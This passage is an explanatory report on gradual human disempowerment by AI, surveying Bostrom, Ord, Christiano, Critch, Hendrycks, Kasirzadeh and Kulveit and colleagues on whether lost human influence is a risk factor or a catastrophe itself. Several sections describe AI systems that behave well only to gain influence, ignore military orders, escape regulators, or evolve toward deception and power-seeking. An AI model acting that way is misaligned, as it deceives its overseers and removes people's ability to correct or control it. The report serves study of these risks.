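# Gradual human disempowerment by AI: a risk factor for later catastrophe or a catastrophe in itself?

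## Definitions and early accounts of gradual loss of control, 2002–2023

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation. For example, a firm might hand its purchasing to AI software because it is cheaper, its competitors might follow, and the ministry that regulates them might buy its own software to keep up. Enough of these decisions could leave people without control of the institutions they depend on, and perhaps unable to regain it, even though nobody seized power.

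Writers concerned about gradual disempowerment disagree about where the harm lies. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller AI harms that add up and weaken society until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse. Jan Kulveit and coauthors consider the permanent loss of human influence a catastrophe in itself, even if no collapse follows. A society that feared only collapse could make itself more resilient while leaving AI in control, which would not prevent the harm that Kulveit and coauthors describe.

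Both positions date from 2024 and 2025, but they rest on two older ideas, existential risk and the existential risk factor. Several people had described scenarios of gradual loss of control before either position was named.

### Bostrom's definition and his whimpers

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out all intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition matters for gradual disempowerment because it lets a disaster count as existential even if nobody dies. This report accordingly defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Intelligent machines would presumably count as Earth-originating intelligent life under Bostrom's definition, so a future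 in which they thrived and people did not might be an existential catastrophe by this report's definition but not by his.

Bostrom arrived at the definition by classifying risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. "Terminal" in this scheme describes how severely a risk harms those it affects, regardless of their number. This report uses "terminal harm" more narrowly, to mean a state that is itself an existential catastrophe, whether or not anything worse follows.

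Bostrom calls an outcome terminal if it annihilates its targets or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of the life they aspire to. His examples include death, a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement. The classification depends largely on permanence. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

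The same paper divides existential risks into four kinds. A *bang* is extinction in a fairly sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a far more technologically capable stage. In a *shriek*, posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or survive only in minute amounts. Badly programmed superintelligence appears among both the bangs and the shrieks, so AI disaster in 2002 mostly meant one powerful system with the wrong goals. Bostrom attributed the gradual loss to evolution within a later, posthuman civilisation.

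An appendix describes how an evolutionary whimper could come about, and much of it resembles the later debate. Machine intelligences and uploads (minds copied from brains into computers) can reproduce almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than humans. The activities that people value may not be the most productive. In that case, agents who spend part of their resources on unproductive pursuits, whom Bostrom calls hobbyists, would be at a disadvantage against agents who spend everything on growth.

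The hobbyists' fate depends on how well property rights are enforced. If enforcement is nearly perfect, they keep what they own, but their holdings become an ever smaller fraction of the total. Otherwise, more efficient competitors take their resources and they die out. These outcomes correspond closely to what later writers call relative disempowerment, where people stay well off but control a shrinking share of what happens, and absolute disempowerment, where they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Bostrom was undecided about the relative case, writing that it "may or may not qualify as a whimper", depending on how much potential goes to waste as types of agent we do not value come to dominate. He judged the outcome by how much of value the future contains, so who is in control matters only through its effect on that.

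Bostrom proposed changing the competition to favour hobbyists, for instance by taxing non-hobbyists. This works only if every society does it, because a society that subsidises its hobbyists will be outcompeted by one that does not. He concluded that the only solution might be a *singleton*, meaning a single independent decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. He also warned that near-term choices might commit civilisation to a course it could not later change, so prevention would have to come before the process started.

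### Ord's risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord simplified the classification. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and sorts such catastrophes by their permanent outcome: extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation), or unrecoverable dystopia (civilisation intact but locked into a terrible form). Kasirzadeh's story would fall under collapse. Permanent human powerlessness could fit only under dystopia, and only if the resulting world had little or no value.

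In its chapter on future risks, the book discusses unaligned AI mainly as a system that seizes control, which Ord finds the most plausible route to existential catastrophe from AI. But it also lists the risk of a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, in which people hand over more and more power and inhuman values increasingly shape what happens. So by 2020, a standard work on the subject counted gradual loss of control as an existential risk in itself.

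Ord also defined existential risk factors, conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. In a March 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he explained that a factor can be measured by comparing the total existential risk as things stand with the total if the factor were gone.

Contribution of a factor = Pr(catastrophe | factor as it stands today) − Pr(catastrophe | factor removed)

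The leading example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Ord put total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that it would be about a tenth lower in a world certain to have no great-power war. The threat of such a war therefore contributes roughly one in sixty, or somewhat more than one percentage point, to the total risk. This estimate compares a world without great-power war to today's world, where it is only a threat. The difference would be larger if the comparison were with a world where war had already broken out, because that world would be riskier than today's.

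Contributions measured this way do not add up to the total, because factors overlap. If better diplomacy has already removed the danger of war, removing another source of international tension will achieve less than it would have alone. Ord also worried about the concept's effect on people's priorities, since nearly everything they already care about can be called a risk factor of some size.

In the same interview, Ord was sceptical of double catastrophes, in which one misfortune weakens the world and another finishes it off. Two independent events that each have a one in a hundred chance coincide once in ten thousand cases, so such combinations matter only if the events are correlated or the first makes the second many times more dangerous. This objection applies to any account in which AI harms accumulate until a shock arrives. The harms and the shock might not be independent, because one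 process of automation could weaken many institutions at once and also generate the shocks. That would have to be shown, though, and Ord said in 2020 that few people had tried to put together the scariest cases.

Under these definitions, something can be both a catastrophe and a risk factor. The forum post *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) described three ways great-power rivalry could lead to existential disaster: tension could hamper cooperation against other dangers, a war could kill everyone directly, or a war could leave survivors too weak to cope with later threats. It estimated a 0.1% to 1% chance of an extinction-level war before 2100 and a 1% to 2% chance of existential disaster from great-power war overall, but noted that some of the underlying figures could change by a factor of ten.

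Ord's subtraction counts every catastrophe that would not occur without the risk factor, whether the factor leads to the catastrophe or is itself the catastrophe. Its result for gradual disempowerment therefore depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. If permanent loss of influence counts as an existential catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe given that loss is one and needs no estimate. If it does not count, one has to estimate how often extinction or collapse would follow.

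A slow process also raises the question of when a catastrophe happens. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (Michael Aird, 2020) pointed out that most discussion imagines discrete, visible events, although the definitions also cover slow catastrophes and even ones that nobody recognises. Ord dates a delayed catastrophe from the point of no return, so a climate catastrophe would happen when humanity locks it in, which may come long before the worst of the damage. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that definitions can differ on more than timing. A catastrophe can be defined *ex post*, by how history turns out, or *ex ante*, by what has happened to humanity's prospects at a given moment, and an *ex ante* definition may refer to either lost potential or lost expected value. If people lost all influence and the machines then happened to build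 a splendid world, there might be no catastrophe under an *ex post* definition, but there might well be one under an *ex ante* definition, dated to the day people lost control.

### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how humans might lose control in an economy full of ordinary AI products, which neither Bostrom nor Ord did in any detail. He offered two connected stories to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. Both assume that researchers fail to achieve intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its user or operator wants.

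Christiano's "going out with a whimper" story distinguishes goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as winning a vote, reducing *reported* crime or raising a life-satisfaction score, from goals that are hard to measure, such as helping a voter work out whom to support, preventing crime or helping someone live well. Trial and error works on the measurable goals. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the existing gap between what institutions can optimise and what people want from them.

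People respond by building proxies, which work for a while and then stop serving their purposes. Companies maximise profit increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them. Investors who try to use their wealth to affect the world are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have done so. At first, people notice bad proxies and fix them. As the system grows more complex, however, this becomes too hard for human reasoning and is handed over to further automated optimisation, again aimed at something measurable. Eventually, the combined effect of millions of optimisers works against large attempts at reform.

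In Christiano's scenario, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really get richer for a time. Educated opinion divides over whether the AI systems' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, and any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Eventually, "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory". People or their descendants may still spread to the stars, but present human values would be only one weak force among many.

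In Christiano's scenario, no event triggers the catastrophe and no one has to die. The harm is humanity's loss of its ability to steer, which makes this an early description of disempowerment as a catastrophe in itself. Christiano calls it a "slow-rolling catastrophe" and does not use the word "existential", but Aird judged that it would count as an existential catastrophe. Unlike Bostrom's "whimpers", it starts now, from present institutions, and does not require a posthuman civilisation first.

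The weak point in Christiano's story is its claim that the loss of control would be permanent. Companies can and do replace bad metrics. YouTube's recommendation system first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. A world of bad proxies that people could still fix in fifty years would be endurable in Bostrom's sense. Christiano claims that fixing them becomes too complicated for people and then meets resistance. That is plausible for systems on which everything else depends, but he asserts it more than he demonstrates it.

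The companion story, "going out with a bang", concerns systems that seek influence. Training searches through vast numbers of possible policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will also score well once it understands its situation, because systems that perform well are given more responsibility. Selecting for good behaviour therefore cannot easily distinguish sincere systems from those that behave well only to gain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often such policies would arise. One reason to expect them is that many different goals would lead to influence-seeking. But training changes systems gradually, and it might settle on roughly the right goals before any system is capable enough to fake good behaviour.

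If influence-seekers spread through the economy, they behave well as long as doing so benefits them. People fix small failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears. Eventually, society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. Then a shock, perhaps a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, causes a few systems to fail. Their failures worsen the disruption and expose more systems to conditions unlike those they were trained in. Those systems fail too, while frightened people make matters worse.

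Much of Christiano's scenario matches the pattern Kasirzadeh would later describe, with hidden fragility, a trigger and a collapse beyond recovery. It differs in two ways. First, the systems stop cooperating as well as breaking down, because once recovery is impossible their incentives change and they care more about who holds influence afterwards. Second, the result is permanent because these systems remain and people cannot get rid of them. Christiano also allows a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders one day issue an order and the automated forces ignore it.

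The two stories are alternatives, but they can also happen in sequence. Christiano describes a rapid transition from the world of bad proxies to "a much worse situation where humans totally lose control". In that sequence, humans keep some control until the transition, and the slow erosion of their control is a risk factor for its sudden loss. If the erosion instead continued to its end, it would itself be the catastrophe.

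### Critch's production web

Christiano's explanation depends on the goals of AI systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021), also an AI researcher, instead attributes the failure to robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to play out whichever agents carry out their steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them, and it makes little difference who walks in front. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to hold back one member.

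Competitive pressure to produce is the dangerous case, and the "production web" is Critch's illustration. It goes roughly like this:

1. Technology firms sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that decline to use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it.
2. The most automated companies, in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with each other. Together they can operate without any input from outside.
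3. Software and robots replace the remaining staff, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become plentiful and very cheap.
4. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Courts see no harm to consumers, since prices are falling.
5. People come to agree that the companies are not serving their long-term interests. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and tied up with basic needs, and nobody can stop them.
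6. The companies no longer need to appease anyone. They use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and finally the oxygen in the air, and humanity dies out.

Critch then varies the details of the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and regulators demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and strict countries relax their rules or lose significance. A fast version, built on automated online organisations, takes a couple of years. The ending is the same each time, and Critch uses this to argue that fixing or shutting down one company leaves the pressure in place for the next.

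Here the final catastrophe is extinction, which follows the loss of control. Ord, though, dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, which would place it at step five, when people can no longer stop the companies, and make step six its delayed effect. The choice of label would make little difference to anyone living through this story, because the same intervention prevents both the loss of control and the extinction. It would matter if the companies went on supplying people forever, because people would then have lost control without going extinct. Critch thinks the companies would not do so, because a supplier that does not need its customers has no motive to keep them alive. This argument holds only if the systems do not value people for their own sake.

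One objection is that if every management system really did what its owners wanted, the companies would have no apparent reason to pursue production past the point where it kills the owners. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters shaped by early business success, so misalignment is already present in the story. A critic can conclude that the production web is an alignment failure repeated across many firms, and that intent-aligned systems would help their owners negotiate limits. Critch regards giving individual agents strong preferences against human marginalisation and reducing competitive pressure as complementary and "arguably necessary". The story leaves open how far competition alone would marginalise humans if alignment succeeded.

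### Hendrycks and natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, generalized the competitive argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), returning to Bostrom's appendix. Evolution by natural selection requires variation among individuals, some form of inheritance, and differences in how successfully individuals leave copies or successors, so it can happen without genes. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Many developers will build many different agents. New versions will resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. The agents that do best in the market or on the battlefield will spread.

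A small advantage is enough for one type of agent to outcompete another. Suppose two types start in equal numbers, one that defers to people and one that acquires resources a little more aggressively. Each round, the number of deferential agents stays the same and the number of aggressive agents grows by 10%. After *n* rounds the aggressive type's share is 1.1ⁿ / (1 + 1.1ⁿ), which is 72% after ten rounds and more than 99% after fifty. The deferential type is outcompeted in Bostrom's relative sense, because its share shrinks even though its numbers don't. Once both types need the same limited resources, it is outcompeted in the absolute sense, and its numbers fall too.

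Hendrycks expects the favoured traits to be "selfish" in the biological sense, meaning that they help an agent persist and spread at others' expense, whether or not it feels greed. He predicts that companies and armies under pressure will prefer agents that automate human roles, and that some of the winning agents will deceive and accumulate power. If such agents exceed human intelligence, humanity could lose control of its future. In this account, that loss of control is itself the catastrophe, and extinction is a further danger. Hendrycks proposes countering these risks through careful design of agents' motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that reward cooperation.

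In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows, because selection can be more or less Darwinian. In domestication, intelligent breeders decide which individuals reproduce and can select for docility and obedience. Customers mostly want products that do as they are told, so even a ruthless market might favour compliant machines. On this view, the deferential type in the numerical example may be the one that leaves 1.1 copies.

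Hendrycks's account of competition contains a partial reply. Competing breeders are not free to choose any trait they like, and a company that keeps people in the loop for safety may lose to one that does not, just as Bostrom's hobbyist-friendly society loses to its neighbour. Buyers can also select only for the obedience they can observe, which is the difficulty Christiano raised about systems that merely seem straightforward. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision. The disagreement is mostly about how much choice competition leaves to the people who do the selecting, and how long they keep doing it.

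## Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, 2024–2025

Researchers usually class disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs as social or ethical risks of AI, and the destruction of humanity by a superintelligent machine as an existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that social harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh posted the first version in January 2024 and the final one, for publication in *Philosophical Studies*, a year later.

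### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Under the *decisive hypothesis*, AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh's main example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that Bostrom popularised. In it, a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources and kills people because they might switch it off.

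Under the *accumulative hypothesis*, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". This wording is narrower than that of the decisive hypothesis. A permanent loss of human influence could be an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, but it is not a collapse if the economy and the state keep running.

Kasirzadeh presents the decisive hypothesis as the conventional view and cites Ord as an explicit supporter. In the passage she quotes, Ord describes a "single decisive event", as opposed to several events whose harm adds up, and calls it the point where humanity failed. She reads this as ruling out a catastrophe made up of many moderate harms.

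Ord's words can also be read differently, because an event can be decisive without being the only cause. The accumulative hypothesis also includes a moment after which recovery is impossible, which could be Ord's point of no return. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord describes climate change as gradual, but she says nobody had made the same point about existential risk from AI. Christiano and Critch had already made it in essays she does not cite, and Ord's book lists a slow slide into an AI-controlled future.

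One of the definitions that Greaves considers avoids the problem by applying to a period of time. An existential catastrophe occurs between times *t*₁ and *t*₂ if

V(*t*₁) − V(*t*₂) > α × [V(*t*₁) − V(extinction)]

Here V is the expected value of the future, V(extinction) is what it would be if humanity immediately died out, and α is a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%. The definition does not require a trigger or a collapse. Suppose extinction has a value of zero, α is 50%, and five successive harms each remove 15% of the remaining value. About 44% is left after the fifth harm (0.85⁵), so an existential catastrophe has occurred over the period, although no single harm came close to being one.

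### How small disruptions become a collapse

Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. She describes four stages:

1. A perturbation, or initial disturbance, starts the process. It can be as small as a software bug in one AI model.
2. The disturbance propagates through connections between systems. A trading error, for example, can set off automated responses across a financial market.
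3. Feedback amplifies it. Some AI systems build on the mistaken output of others, and the errors grow as they circulate.
4. The whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

A simplified power grid illustrates how slow weakening and a small trigger combine. Suppose ten power stations share the load equally, each running at 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other nine rise to about 89% and keep running. If demand has slowly risen until each station runs at 95%, the same failure pushes the other nine to about 106%, and they all shut down. Above 90%, a single failure overloads the remaining stations. Someone who judged the grid only by its record of blackouts would see no difference between 80% and 95%.

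Kasirzadeh applies the four stages to the economy, politics and the military, which also affect one another. In one of her political examples, governments expand AI surveillance, citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken. Because resistance only makes things worse, the example fits Jedlička's complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that all the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario reinforces the risk. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that society becomes more fragile overall.

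Her two pathways differ in three respects:

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Rapid, reaching every important part of society | Selective, through particular clusters of connected systems |
| Development | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Gradual build-up of interacting disruptions that erodes resilience |

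On the decisive pathway, society has little chance to correct itself, because every resource the superintelligence gains helps it gain more. On the accumulative pathway, society can correct itself at first but gradually loses the ability. No single AI application on this pathway needs to be able to threaten humanity, so developers could test each one separately and still miss the danger.

### The perfect storm MISTER

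Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for five kinds of harm: **m**anipulation, **i**nsecurity, **s**urveillance and erosion of **t**rust, **e**conomic destabilisation, and **r**ights infringement.

By 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people whom AI systems have manipulated once are easier to manipulate again. Criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the kind of mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states, so people censor themselves, and AI systems single out individuals for discriminatory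 scrutiny.

The economy in Kasirzadeh's scenario is also unstable. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. Kasirzadeh stipulates these figures as part of the story rather than forecasting them. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resist the necessary taxes. The world has split into American-led and Chinese-led economic blocs, and automated trading systems interact in ways that destabilise markets.

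Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity and essential services. Financial markets crash, and the economic damage sets off protests and riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, while errors in other AI systems spread through healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly fought with AI weapons and without legal limits.

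Kasirzadeh says that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the attack in the scenario is much larger than that. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To find out how much the accumulated harms contribute, one would have to compare the attack's effects with those of the same attack on a resilient society, much as Ord measures a risk factor by imagining the world without it. The scenario's pathogens also play no part in the final sequence, although they offer a more direct route to extinction than a market crash does.

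Human influence declines throughout the scenario. Manipulation undermines people's autonomy, surveillance weakens democracy, and AI systems take over even their own maintenance and improvement. These losses contribute to the collapse by leaving people less able to trust one another and respond to a crisis. If neither the cyberattack nor anything else triggered a collapse, the people of 2040 would still have lost much of their influence, but under the accumulative hypothesis, this would not be an existential catastrophe. Lost influence is therefore a risk factor in her account. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and coauthors, cites her hypothesis as related work but treats the permanent loss of influence as the catastrophe.

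Much of the influence in MISTER also passes to other people. Governments run the surveillance, and a few technology companies hold the most capable AI and much of the wealth. This concentration of power could weaken society's resilience even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

### From collapse to unrecoverable collapse

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses of civilisations caused neither human extinction nor unrecoverable collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

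This reply explains how a collapse could spread, but not why people could never rebuild. COVID-19 is an awkward example because economies and supply chains largely recovered from it. Interconnection could make rebuilding harder if it left no undamaged region to help the others, but Kasirzadeh does not develop that argument. Her scenario ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility, which is short of a definite existential catastrophe.

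Kasirzadeh does not have to show that recovery from a collapse would be impossible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and argues that its takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a collapse could count as one if humanity had a 1% chance of recovering, but it would be much harder to classify that way if the chance were 60%. Kasirzadeh does not estimate the chance of recovery or describe a mechanism that would keep it low for centuries.

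The other objection she considers is that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how AI affects society, and that it can guide monitoring of critical thresholds and early warning signs. She recommends computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

However, Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the thresholds to later work, suggesting only that they be set by combining risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring. For the simplified power grid, one can calculate that the danger begins at 90% of capacity, but nobody has a comparable figure for public trust or unemployment. Without such figures, it is hard to distinguish a society that is approaching collapse from one that is coping with many problems.

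Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason why the accumulative hypothesis would be less likely than the decisive one. She makes a reasonable case that AI harms could be connected, which partly answers Ord's doubt that separate misfortunes would coincide. But a possible connection is only weak evidence of how likely collapse is, and the paper includes no simulations or probabilities.

### Vredenburgh's use of the distinction

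Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, used Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise the model of AI risk in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. The paper describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might prevent people from building extremely powerful AI (a "technical plateau"), or humanity might ban it (a "cultural plateau"). If people build it, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

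Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their probabilities of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed. With a 50% chance of failure at every stage, the result would be about 6%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count as destruction extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude "mere loss of control", in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in their personal lives. By that standard, humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions and still survive.

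In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Vredenburgh objects that a technical plateau would not guarantee survival. If the danger comes from using AI throughout connected institutions, even systems that never become extremely powerful could make those institutions fragile. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash. As long as banks could borrow from one another, shortages at individual banks did not lead to stricter rules. Once reserves fell far enough, the banking system could no longer absorb a shock.

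The comparison also casts doubt on Cappelen and colleagues' preferred strategy of using an AI accident to win support for a ban, because a system that absorbs accidents until it reaches a tipping point may give no useful warning. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing resilience directly, as central banks do when they calculate how a bank would fare in a sudden downturn, but acknowledges that researchers have yet to develop such tests for society's exposure to AI.

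Vredenburgh also doubts that the precautionary principle would lead to a ban. Roughly, under this principle, decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. One more AI deployment adds very little risk and may bring clear benefits, so the principle would probably permit it. All deployments together might be risky enough to forbid, but the principle does not specify whether to judge them separately or together.

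Cappelen and colleagues replied that their model already covers accumulative risks because it looks ahead thousands of years. If relatively weak AI systems caused extinction over several centuries, they would count as powerful enough to threaten humanity, and there would have been no technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent, but it means people could not tell whether they had reached a plateau just by looking at what AI systems can do now.

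On precaution, they agreed that gradual risks are politically difficult. They argued that an ideal decision-maker would consider how each year of AI use makes later use harder to reverse, and would ban it once the total risk passed an acceptable level. They conceded that it may be hard to tell when that has happened, a difficulty that Kasirzadeh's thresholds also raise.

Later writers have used "accumulative" more broadly than Kasirzadeh did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists power concentration, value lock-in and enfeeblement as accumulative risks, although any of them could become permanent without a collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to the effects of repeated everyday use of AI and contrasts these effects with existential threats.

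### Monitoring and central oversight

Kasirzadeh proposes a different form of governance for each pathway. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the banking system as a whole. For decisive risks, she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict development rules and coordinated emergency responses. A tiered system would combine the two and build on existing institutions.

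She also wants researchers to give the accumulation of social harms as much attention as the failure of superintelligent systems. Separate frameworks for ethical, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where harms can build up without anyone being responsible for noticing them.

The monitoring network would depend on the thresholds that the paper leaves open, though regulators could begin by collecting data on incidents and their effects on other sectors. To detect a loss of human influence that was not leading to collapse, they would also have to track, for instance, whether citizens could still change government policy.

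## Loss of human influence as the catastrophe itself, 2025

People could lose their influence over a society that still had a growing economy, regular elections and little crime. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four coauthors published in January 2025, is mainly about this possibility. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, makes the same case.

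Christiano's stories depend on AI systems having the wrong goals. Kulveit and coauthors think society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did the job it was given. Their argument therefore addresses how far competition alone would marginalise people if alignment succeeded, a question Critch's production web left open.

### The six claims

The argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems, such as the economy and the state, mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
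2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
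5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread. A rich company can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If several systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and coauthors call a system "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, and apply the word to societies as well as to AI. They do not claim that present institutions are just.

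The second claim distinguishes explicit control from implicit alignment. When a town's voters tell the council to keep the hospital open, they exercise explicit control. Local employers also want a hospital, because sick workers cost them money. This is implicit alignment, because nobody has to campaign for them to want it. If the employers replace their workers with machines, they lose that reason to want a hospital, and the voters have to save it by themselves.

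The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which is hard to test. Kulveit and coauthors say that people overlook implicit alignment "because we have never seen its absence". That also means nobody has seen how well voting works without it. The available evidence comes from partial cases, such as states that rely on oil revenue.

### How institutions could stop needing people

In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) pays for labour, a share that has stayed roughly stable for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The two figures overlap because people spend what they earn. Companies pay people to make things and then sell them to people, so production follows human wants without anyone planning it.

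If AI does the work more cheaply than people, companies pay for AI instead of workers. Households then have less to spend, and automated companies may trade mainly with one another, as in Critch's production web. Rising wages would not show that workers were safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

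Culture depends on people to spread ideas and customs, and some of these spread even though they harm the people who hold them. But an ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems can create, pass on and respond to ideas themselves, ideas can survive without people, and this limit no longer applies.

Kulveit and coauthors offer an early example in "Sydney", a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney is a weak example of an idea that doesn't depend on people, because it spread through people's fascination with it, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to suppress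 it.

The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies supply the tax revenue, and machines do the policing and the paperwork, a government has much less to lose by mistreating its citizens.

### Why repairing one system can burden another

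Kulveit and coauthors argue that the influence these systems have on one another can work for or against people. One system can correct another, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes.

Even a well-meant correction can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose automation eliminates most wages, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can buy what they need again, but only as long as the government keeps paying them. The government no longer depends on them for revenue, so if it later ignores them, they can't put pressure on it by withholding taxes or going on strike, while it can threaten to stop their payments.

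This shows that redistribution is not enough by itself, but not that it does harm. Pensioners in many democracies already live largely on state payments, and politicians compete for their votes. Kulveit and coauthors could answer that those democracies still depend on workers, who expect to become pensioners. Redistribution might also leave people less dependent if it gave them shares in AI companies and a government could not easily take those shares away.

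### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Under relative disempowerment, "humans retain significant wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms" but lose economic influence relative to AI. Under absolute disempowerment, people "struggle to meet even basic needs despite living in an ostensibly wealthy economy". The same distinction applies to culture and the state:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
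|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are well off but direct a shrinking share of economic activity | AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a mostly machine-made culture | People cannot understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services are good and elections continue, but votes change little | The state pursues its own survival and denies people basic freedoms |

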